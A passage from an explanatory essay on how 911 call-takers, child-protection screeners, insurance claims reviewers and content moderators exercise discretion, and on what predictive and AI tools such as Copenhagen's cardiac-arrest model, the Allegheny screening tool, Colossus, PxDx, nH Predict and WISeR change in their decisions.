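Gillooly analysed the recording line by line. The caller began by saying she didn't know what was happening. She mentioned two suitcases and wondered whether the men lived there. The call-taker asked whether she thought they had been breaking in, and she said she had no idea. He asked whether they had kicked the door in, and she said they had pushed it. He asked what the suitcases had to do with anything, and then which apartment the men "broke into", although she had never agreed that they had broken in. She suggested again that they might just have had trouble with their key.

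The call-taker could have coded the incident as a suspicious circumstance or a citizen needing assistance, but he chose breaking and entering, which had a higher priority. The dispatcher told officers that two suspects had "barged their way" into the home and had suitcases. The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a sign that the men might live there, but over the radio they sounded like something for carrying stolen goods. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. Within six minutes of meeting Henry Louis Gates Jr., one of the country's most prominent African-American scholars, Crowley had arrested him for disorderly conduct, according to the Cambridge Review Committee's *Missed Opportunities, Shared Responsibilities* (2010).

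Many commentators saw racial profiling by the officer. The committee thought both men had missed chances to calm things down, and did not seriously examine the 911 call. Gillooly's account explains well why Crowley arrived expecting burglars, but it explains the arrest less well. An officer soon radioed that a man at the house said he lived there, and the charge was for Gates's behavior, not how he got in. Race may have affected the decision to arrest him whatever the code had been. Gillooly accepts that nobody can know what a milder code would have changed.

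### How one call-taker's alarm reaches the officer

In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) examined 20,764 calls to an emergency call centre in southeast Michigan about mental-health crises and public assaults. Calls reached the centre's 31 call-takers more or less at random, so each should have received a similar mix. But the call-takers differed by more than chance would explain in how often they coded the same kinds of call as high priority.

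Researchers can use those differences to estimate how the code itself affects officers' ratings. In an invented example, one call-taker codes 500 of 1,000 calls as high priority, and a colleague with the same mix of calls codes 300 of 1,000 that way. Officers who attend then rate 284 of the first call-taker's incidents as high priority and 200 of the colleague's. Since the calls were alike, the 200 extra high-priority codes must account for the 84 extra high ratings, or 42 extra ratings for every 100 extra codes.

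That matches her finding that a high-priority code at dispatch made an officer about 42 percentage points more likely to rate the incident as high priority at the scene, which is about three times the average likelihood. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarises the effect of an alarmist call-taker as a sixfold increase for mental-health calls and a doubling for assaults. The gap is plausible because an assault tends to leave injuries and witnesses, while a person in a mental-health crisis can look ill or dangerous depending on what the officer expects.

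The estimate applies to borderline calls, since those are the ones call-takers code differently. It also assumes that call-takers influence officers only through the code, but an alarmist might also write more frightening notes. The study can't show which call-takers were right. Those who rarely coded calls as high priority may have been sending officers unprepared into real danger. The study also did not test whether alarmed officers use more force.

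### Software that listens for cardiac arrest

If call-takers differ this much, software that processes every call the same way could help. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran the best-known trial of such software in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019, and reported it in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). A machine-learning model analyzed calls to the city's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, and calculated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it.

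The researchers compared 654 calls in which the model had correctly suspected an arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could easily explain the small differences (*P* = 0.15 for recognition). Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 percent of arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers.

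Dispatchers had good reason to be wary of the alerts. More than four in five were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. Obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. That is only a 2.7 percent increase in such dispatches, which seems worthwhile if a city has ambulances to spare. If it doesn't, some of those 28 journeys will delay help for somebody else, and whoever sets the alert threshold decides for every caller how to weigh those delays against the arrests caught.

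The trial is weaker evidence against alerts than it looks. The researchers designed it to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement in recognition, but that was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the cardiac arrests.

### Seattle's prompts to send fewer ambulances

Software in Seattle looks for patients who may need less help, whereas the Copenhagen software looked for those who needed more. Beekman (2026) reported that AI from Corti, a Danish company, had been listening to Seattle's medical 911 calls for more than two years without callers' knowledge. It prompts dispatchers to refer some callers to nurses at a Texas call centre instead of sending an ambulance right away. A wrong prompt could leave a seriously ill person waiting, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could have wasted an ambulance journey.

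According to GeekWire, the live prompts began in December 2023, and the fire department's medical director said they had increased the number of calls sent to the nurses. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council in September 2026 that calls were rising rapidly and he had a limited number of units to send. He said dispatchers make the final decision, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). He also acknowledged that the department was not tracking the diverted calls.

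Without that tracking, the department can't know how often a prompt led a dispatcher to divert someone who needed an ambulance. EMS1 describes a 71-year-old woman with a heart condition who waited ten hours for an ambulance that a nurse had ordered. When it came, she didn't answer her phone, and the crew left. Someone found her body weeks later, and her estate has sued. It isn't clear that the wait killed her or that the software played any part. Officials are considering tracking ambulance waits after the concerns about the nurse line and the software, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

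In 2019 a City of Seattle technology officer told the fire department that AI might worsen racial or gender bias in life-or-death decisions, and recommended that it plan to tell the public. Almost nothing seems to have come of this, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) is dated 31 August, more than two and a half years after the live prompts began, and still labels the tool a pilot. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, said in The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) that "the governance is not matching the stakes", though he does not oppose all use of AI on 911 calls.

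### AI agents on the non-emergency line

Most AI agents that talk to callers work on non-emergency lines. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, cites a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals and reports that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. "Evaluating" may mean little more than considering it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

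An AI agent called AVA in Lake County, Indiana, took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Smith (2026), in *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, reports that the Colorado Springs police launched a similar agent in September. New Orleans has gone slightly further by using AI on 911 calls, where it screens some duplicate reports of car crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

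KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* describes such an agent in the most detail. The county's centre gets about 850,000 calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency. Officials say about 70 percent of those are routine, such as questions about office hours or how to file a police report. The agent, due to start on 4 December 2026, can answer these in 30 languages and send details by text or email. This could shorten the wait for other callers.

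The other 30 percent come to about 180,000 calls a year. Some people ring the non-emergency line because they have underestimated their problem or don't want to be a nuisance. An elderly man might ask when the clinic opens and mention in passing that his arm has gone numb. A good call-taker would stop and ask about the arm. The centre's director says the agent is "very sensitive" and will transfer a call to a person right away at any sign of an emergency. Human call-takers also learn to err on the side of over-response, though here a false alarm takes up only a dispatcher's time.

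Published error rates for these agents are hard to find, and the number of calls an agent has handled does not show how often it makes mistakes. If one in 1,000 of Salt Lake's non-emergency calls hid an emergency and the agent missed one in 50 of those, 12 people a year would not get help in time, even though the agent's average accuracy would look almost perfect. Human call-takers miss emergencies too, so a centre would need to measure error rates for both. It could listen to a sample of the calls each had closed and check how many of those callers dialled 911 soon afterwards.

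### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

A child-protection screener has a large collection of government records about the family, which a 911 call-taker usually lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the hotline must refer certain allegations, including sexual abuse and bodily injury, for investigation. For most other allegations, the screener decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means a social worker will visit.

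The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 because screeners could not make systematic use of hundreds of pieces of data during a call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked at the time. One statistical model estimated the probability that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. Both models used records of earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with the call. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score for any child in the case.

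For example, an older child might score 7 for removal and 12 for a new report, and a younger child 9 and 18. The screener would see 18, the highest of the four scores. If that 18 had been for removal, the tool would have labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener could still close the call if a supervisor approved.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the criticism that using one score for a household makes whole families "risky by association". Families who rely on public services also leave more records for the models to use than families who pay for private help. The two models predict removal and a second report, rather than abuse itself. Removal is partly the agency's own decision, and a neighbour with a grudge can make a second report.

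Besides the tool's risk score, screeners have what the caller has just told them, and they can consider whether somebody investigated the family last month. They may suspect that a father fighting for custody has exaggerated, or hear from a teacher that a child came to school hungry today. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes research finding that screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the risk the tool predicted. The score estimated what would happen over the coming months, while a screener had to decide whether this call warranted a visit, so relying less on the score was not necessarily stubbornness.

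### When the score was wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues could test what screeners added because the tool malfunctioned. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screener had a real choice.

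Screeners paid attention to the tool. After its introduction they chose different calls to investigate, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the agency had no capacity for more. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Investigations also became somewhat more likely to lead to services for the family.

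Screeners were also good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. The screeners had apparently found real problems that the displayed scores did not reflect.

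Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all families the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were correct. Many of the errors were small, which must partly explain this. But screeners, like 911 call-takers, may also worry more about doing too little than too much. A child's death after a screener closed the call may cause a scandal, while a needless investigation seldom attracts notice.

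The researchers conclude that people should keep the power to overrule such tools. The evidence supports that for the office they studied, but a "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the model should have computed, and even the correct score could misjudge a family. The screeners could also see the original records, so they might have reached the same decisions without the tool and never noticed that a score was wrong. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and screeners who start with a score on the screen may be more prone to automation bias.

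### Race with and without the screener

Racial disparity is a long-standing concern in child protection, where needless investigations can harm families and missed ones can harm children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after screeners began using the tool, they investigated slightly fewer calls about black children and slightly more about white children. The researchers concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened the disparity.

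According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the tool would have made racially biased decisions if it had decided alone, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Removing the human could therefore change a good deal, even if adding a score to a human decision changes little.

The county designed the tool to advise screeners, so its defenders can fairly object that the comparison is with a system nobody used. The comparison still matters because other agencies might be tempted to automate the decision. By 2021, 26 states had at least considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

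A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were better. If black families have longer records because officials have watched them more closely, then part of the gap in scores reflects that scrutiny rather than greater danger to children, and screeners were right to discount it. If more black children were in danger, perhaps because of poverty, then narrowing the gap could have left some of them without help. Comparing investigation rates can't settle which is true. Researchers would also need to know what happened to the children in the calls that screeners closed.

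### Language models and case notes

Child-welfare researchers have mostly used LLMs to read case files. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that feared its caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger after the children had seen him throw things. The researchers used an LLM and a tool that sorts text by topic to check whether later case notes showed progress towards those goals.

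The tools could help track whether a case was progressing or going off course, which might prompt a caseworker to fill a gap. But they failed to detect developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, which were the ones caseworkers most wanted help with.

The researchers conclude that LLMs cannot and should not replace frontline decisions. Their test doesn't show that LLMs cannot, because it used an older model that could run on local computers, as did the St. Louis housing experiments. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only what the caseworker wrote down, and a worker who senses that a child is afraid of someone in the room may not record that.

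## Insurance claims adjusters and medical reviewers

Car insurance adjusters decide how much an accident victim gets, and they work for the company that has to pay. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross studied how they did this in the 1960s for his book *Settled out of Court* (1970, revised 1980). His later article *Insurance Claims Complaints* groups adjusters with patrol officers, tax auditors and building inspectors, as junior employees who determine what people's legal rights amount to in practice. He thought that nobody had meant to give them discretion, and that they had it because nobody supervised them closely.

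### How adjusters settled car accidents

In most American states at the time, an injured driver had to prove that the other driver had been careless. Under a rule called contributory negligence, injured drivers who had been even slightly careless themselves got nothing. To apply this law properly, an adjuster had to find out how fast each car was going and who had looked where. Adjusters had too many files for that, so they mostly judged fault by the type of accident. They blamed drivers who hit another car from behind or turned left across oncoming traffic.

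Suppose a woman with one brake light out brakes at a junction, and the car behind hits her. Under contributory negligence, a court might deny her whole claim because of the broken light, much as the Dutch rule took a whole benefit from parents over a small shortfall. An adjuster would typically treat the crash as a rear-end collision and pay, perhaps a little less because of the light. This habit was quick, and it also softened contributory negligence for years before most states replaced it with rules that divide the loss according to fault.

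Adjusters also paid small claims they doubted. If a claimant would accept $400 and a court case would cost the insurer $1,000, paying was cheaper even if the insurer expected to win. Claimants benefited, including some who weren't hurt, but the insurer did this to save money and the adjuster did it to close the file.

Bargaining mostly favoured the better negotiator. Claimants with lawyers could threaten to sue and tended to get more. Those without lawyers often did not know what their claims were worth, and an adjuster could offer someone behind on the rent a low sum in cash that week. Lawyers also tend to pick stronger cases, so the gap in payments overstates their effect. Still, Ross concluded that the law as adjusters applied it was simpler, more generous and less equal than the law in the books.

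### Putting a price on pain

An adjuster can add up medical bills and lost wages, but there is no bill for pain. To estimate its value, adjusters in Ross's day commonly multiplied the medical bills by a rule-of-thumb number. Many insurers later turned to Colossus, which CLM, an association of claims professionals, describes as a rules-based program with about 600 injury profiles.

The adjuster reads the medical records and enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis. The Colossus program assigns severity points to the injuries, multiplies them by a dollar value per point the insurer has chosen, and shows a settlement range. An injury given 60 points at $50 a point, for example, would come out at around $3,000. The program does not determine who caused the accident or whether a witness is believable, according to the Consumer Federation of America, so the adjuster still makes those judgments.

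People also set the value of a point. The Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* describes a "benchmark session", in which experienced adjusters value hypothetical claims to set the program's starting point. The insurer can adjust that starting point later, for instance by removing unusual settlements from the data. Suppose ten people with the same injury received settlements, eight of $3,000 and two of $8,000. The average is $4,000, or $3,000 without the two large ones. If the insurer removed those two and tuned the program to the new average, it would offer every later claimant with that injury a quarter less, without any adjuster deciding to pay less.

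A report co-written by the former Allstate manager in the Tribune's story warned that insurers could manipulate such programs to underpay people (Consumer Federation of America, 2012). State regulators had already spent 18 months examining Allstate's use of Colossus. In 2010 the company agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states (Claims Journal, 2010). New York's insurance superintendent said the regulators had found "no systemic underpayment" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Allstate Agrees to 10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims*). They did find that Allstate had tuned the program differently in different regions (Automotive Fleet).

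That largely clears Allstate of the worst charge, but it weakens the main argument for the software, which was consistency. Some regional variation may be fair, since juries in some places award more. Allstate also agreed not to require or reward adjusters to settle at the Colossus figure, so an adjuster is free to pay more to a pianist with a broken finger.

### Cigna's batch denials

Health insurers employ nurses and doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. At Cigna, a program called PxDx checks whether the treatment on a bill is one the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, a company doctor can refuse the claim in a batch with others. ProPublica reported in 2023, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

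A doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds, and someone who did read it might find a sound reason for an unusual test. Cigna has said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, cheap procedures and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment, but patients can still be left with the bill. In a Connecticut case over the same program, Cigna argued that the plaintiffs relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood its process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

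The plaintiffs in the main case, in California, allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case continue that year, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. But he accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six named plaintiffs could not claim PxDx had refused their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can easily be wrong about whether PxDx was used, because they see only the refusal and not the process behind it.

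Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Both sides proposed a timetable that month in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent everyone affected, and the arguments over that request would run until March 2027. The court had already set the trial for November 2027. It has not decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

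### Predicting how long a patient will stay

Many older Americans leave the hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, covers the stay only if the patient needs such care every day and "as a practical matter" can get it only there. The reviewer has to judge what is practical. A woman recovering from a broken hip might manage at home if her husband can lift her, but if he is 84, the reviewer has to decide how much lifting to expect of him.

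naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, makes these decisions for many members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. It uses a tool called nH Predict, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes in some detail. Drawing on past patients, the tool estimates how long someone will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need afterwards. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other clinicians, use the estimate to plan the patient's return home and to help choose when to review the stay.

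About 2,000 coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it. When they are unsure, they escalate the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says that only these doctors refuse care, that they look at each patient individually, and that they don't rely on nH Predict.

The plaintiffs allege that the tool replaced the doctors' judgment in practice. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that naviHealth had set employees a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's estimates. Such a target gives a coordinator a reason to refer the woman with the broken hip to a doctor as the predicted date approaches, so the estimate could affect her care even if the doctor never saw it.

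The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and its algorithm, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase could have come from new staff or new targets as much as from the algorithm. The finding also doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

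In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and on staff incentives, but not the tool's source code. The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their plans because software had replaced the review they were promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence that courts can't revise prices filed with a regulator, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

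The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Even if the plaintiffs win, the verdict will be about who made the decisions, because the court can't consider in this case whether patients needed longer stays.

### Why a 90 percent reversal rate proves little

The original complaint against UnitedHealth alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed such refusals, and that patients won more than 90 percent of those appeals. With so few appeals, it is very hard to tell from the success rate how many of the refusals were wrong.

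Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, and that appeals always reach the right answer.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 10 | 500 |
| Successful appeals | 9 | 100 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 20% |
| Fewest possible wrong refusals | 9 | 100 |
| Most possible wrong refusals | 999 | 600 |

At insurer A, 990 people never appealed. A made between nine and 999 mistakes, depending on how many of those people were wrongly refused. Insurer B has a much lower reversal rate but at least 100 proven mistakes. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They may have the clearest cases, the most persistent doctors, or relatives with time to make phone calls.

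The outcome of a real appeal isn't always right either. A doctor may send in a missing scan, and a refusal that was reasonable on the original file is then wrong on the new one. An insurer may give in because arguing costs more than paying, much as Ross's adjusters did.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong than appeals do. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of refused requests for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, and insurers reversed about 82 percent of those refusals. But when reviewers for the federal health department's inspector general examined a sample of such refusals from 2019, they found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. The difference in years can hardly explain a gap this large. Even at 13 percent, many people are going without care they were entitled to, and most of them probably never appealed.

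### Paying companies by the refusal

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, until the government began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in January 2026. The pilot covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private technology companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

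The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the payment for refusing a service starts from the service's average cost in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If the service cost $1,000 and the company's share came to 10 percent (an invented figure), the company would earn $100 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

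CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the companies and cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. But a doctor who has been refused in advance can appeal only after treating the patient and submitting a claim, with no assurance that Medicare will pay (DLA Piper, 2026). If the doctor and patient give up, the company keeps its payment for a wrong refusal unless an audit catches it.

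Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do more than sign. The companies approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to the Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, so the doctors approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first check. They may have corrected the software's mistakes or only received missing paperwork. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests, but a lower rate is to be expected for WISeR because it covers services that the government already considered prone to waste.

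The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from health records covering its first six months. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states got 15 percent fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. Levin-Scherz also notes that the records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the drop among patients the pilot covers could be larger.

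Some of that missing care was probably wasteful. The treatments WISeR targets are generally low-value, though they help some patients. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Records of refusals and appeals won't settle the question either, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval. Indiana's welfare system also deterred people who never received a formal refusal.

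The pilot started badly. In February CMS told Genzeon, the contractor for New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, although initial decisions were due within three. CMS also told Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, which hadn't sent any decision letters in Arizona, blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said neither had affected clinical review.

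The letters became public through a lawsuit by EFF, a digital-rights group. EFF had earlier released about 1,000 pages of other records on the pilot, which it says show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, found delayed approvals and frustrated doctors in the same records. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals' association ran the survey, and a senator who opposes the pilot published it.

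The Senate narrowly declined in July to take up a repeal, but Congress could still stop the WISeR pilot in the next spending bill. A House committee has approved a ban on funding the pilot, and current government funding expires on 11 December 2026.

### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

Several states now require a clinician to make or review refusals of care on medical grounds. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas went further that September and barred reviewers from using an automated decision system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since January 2026, Nebraska has not allowed a refusal to be based solely on AI. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

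The wording matters because doctors signed Cigna's batch denials. A law that only requires a clinician's decision might have allowed those denials, but Arizona's requirement of individual review would be harder to satisfy in 1.2 seconds. The law doesn't specify how long each review should take, though, so an insurer that gives its doctors 500 files a day could still technically comply.

These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law generally overrides state rules for employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly and, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs found, for Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules do require a suitably qualified health professional to review such refusals by Medicare Advantage plans.

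### Agents that pay small claims

Insurers have automated more of the work on small property claims, where a mistake costs less. The American insurer Lemonade says that its bot, AI Jim, paid a customer for a stolen coat in three seconds in 2016, and that software now handles more than half of its claims from start to finish. In Australia, Allianz introduced seven AI agents in 2025 for claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz says the agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, then calculate a payment, which a person approves. Some travel insurers use airline data to pay automatically for delayed flights, which requires no judgment.

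Nearly all the published results on AI claims handling concern speed and come from the insurers, and independent evidence on accuracy is scarce. In 2021 the insurer Lemonade boasted that its AI looked for "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' videos. Critics feared that the AI would penalise people for a disability or their ethnicity. The company withdrew the statement and said that it doesn't let AI reject claims.

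Lemonade's rule is like naviHealth's, which lets coordinators approve care but allows only doctors to refuse it. Lemonade's rule protects customers from being refused by a machine, but not from a low offer. If a customer loses A$450 of food and receives A$300, the claim counts as paid, and many people won't argue over the remaining A$150.

Agents could also end the habit Ross described of paying small doubtful claims because investigating them cost more than they were worth. An agent can check the weather records for every claim of spoiled freezer food at almost no cost, so an insurer could start contesting claims it used to let through. It would catch more invented losses, but it would also contest claims from honest people who can't prove what was in the freezer.

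## Content moderators

Content moderators decide which posts stay on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They usually decide in under a minute, often about a stranger in another country, while an insurance adjuster may have a file for weeks.

### A queue, a manual and a score

The information scholar Sarah Roberts began interviewing moderators around 2010, when few people knew the job existed. In *Behind the Screen* (2019), she describes contractors at a Silicon Valley company she calls MegaTech, who quickly judged a queue of user-reported videos under internal rules that users couldn't see. One moderator objected, without success, that the rules did not count blackface as hate speech. He also noticed that the company left up graphic videos of the war in Syria but had moderators delete similar footage of Mexico's drug war, because somebody on the policy team had decided that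 the public needed to see only the videos from Syria.

In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick traces where such rules came from. Facebook's early moderators had about a page of guidance, and beyond that they were supposed to delete whatever felt wrong to them. This worked for a small team in one office, but not once the company had hundreds of millions of users and moderators in several countries whose instincts disagreed. Facebook then replaced the standard with detailed rules. Meta's current policy is more than 26,000 words long, and that of Bluesky, a much smaller network, is about 3,000 (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026).

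Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an article for The Verge about a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, describes moderators who handled as many as 400 posts a day, often in under 30 seconds each. Checkers reviewed a sample of each moderator's decisions against a target of 95 percent accuracy.

Accuracy here meant agreement with the manual as the checker understood it. A benefit clerk can quietly accept a late form, but a moderator who leaves up a harmless post that breaks the wording of a rule risks having it recorded as an error. Moderators therefore have less room to make exceptions than most of Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats. But they still have to classify each post, and they can't always tell from the manual whether a remark is a threat or a joke.

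### "The Terror of War"

In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted a series of photographs on Facebook that he thought had changed the history of warfare. One was "The Terror of War", the 1972 picture of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it and suspended him. It also removed the picture when the newspaper Aftenposten and then the prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it. Facebook first said that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. After protests around the world it allowed the picture, citing its historical importance.

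Reuters reported the following month that Facebook's trainers had used this famous photograph as an example. They had told moderators to remove it despite its history, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented to being photographed. A moderator who deleted it was therefore following the training, and need not have been hurried or failed to recognise the picture.

The trainers' position has some merit. A ban on pictures of naked children is right in nearly every case, and a moderator with 30 seconds can't research where a photograph came from. Consent matters too, although Kim Phuc, by then in her fifties, defended the picture. But the rule included no way to weigh the harm of showing an image against the harm of hiding it. In October 2016, Facebook announced that it would start to allow more posts that broke its rules if they were newsworthy or important to the public.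 This works much like a hardship clause, but a prime minister had taken up the case for this photograph, and most users who want an exception can't count on that kind of support.

Other posts need similar judgments. A gay man may use a slur affectionately about himself, and a comedian may repeat a racist's words to mock them. A video of an execution can be propaganda or evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied partly on videos posted to social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited in its reports and found that about 11 percent were gone, though the people who posted them may have deleted some.

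Moderators reviewing posts about suicide have to judge how urgent they are, much as dispatchers do with calls. Facebook's rules, which The Guardian published from leaked documents in 2017, allowed people to livestream self-harm because viewers might be able to help. Moderators were to remove the footage once there was no longer a chance of helping, which required someone to judge when that point had come.

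### Matching known images

The oldest kind of automated moderation recognises copies. After a person decides that an image is forbidden, software computes a short code from it, called a hash, and stores the code in a database. The platform then removes any upload with a matching code. This works very well for images of child sexual abuse, where no context makes a copy acceptable.

Whoever adds an image to the bank makes the moral choice for every later copy, regardless of who posts it or why. Meta once added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia by mistake. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed the removals and 98 percent of them had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case. Meta's reviewers had reached the right answer about 210 times, but each decision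 helped only the person who had appealed. Similarly, Australia's welfare agency obeyed each tribunal order on Robodebt but went on averaging everyone else's income.

### Classifiers and the choice of threshold

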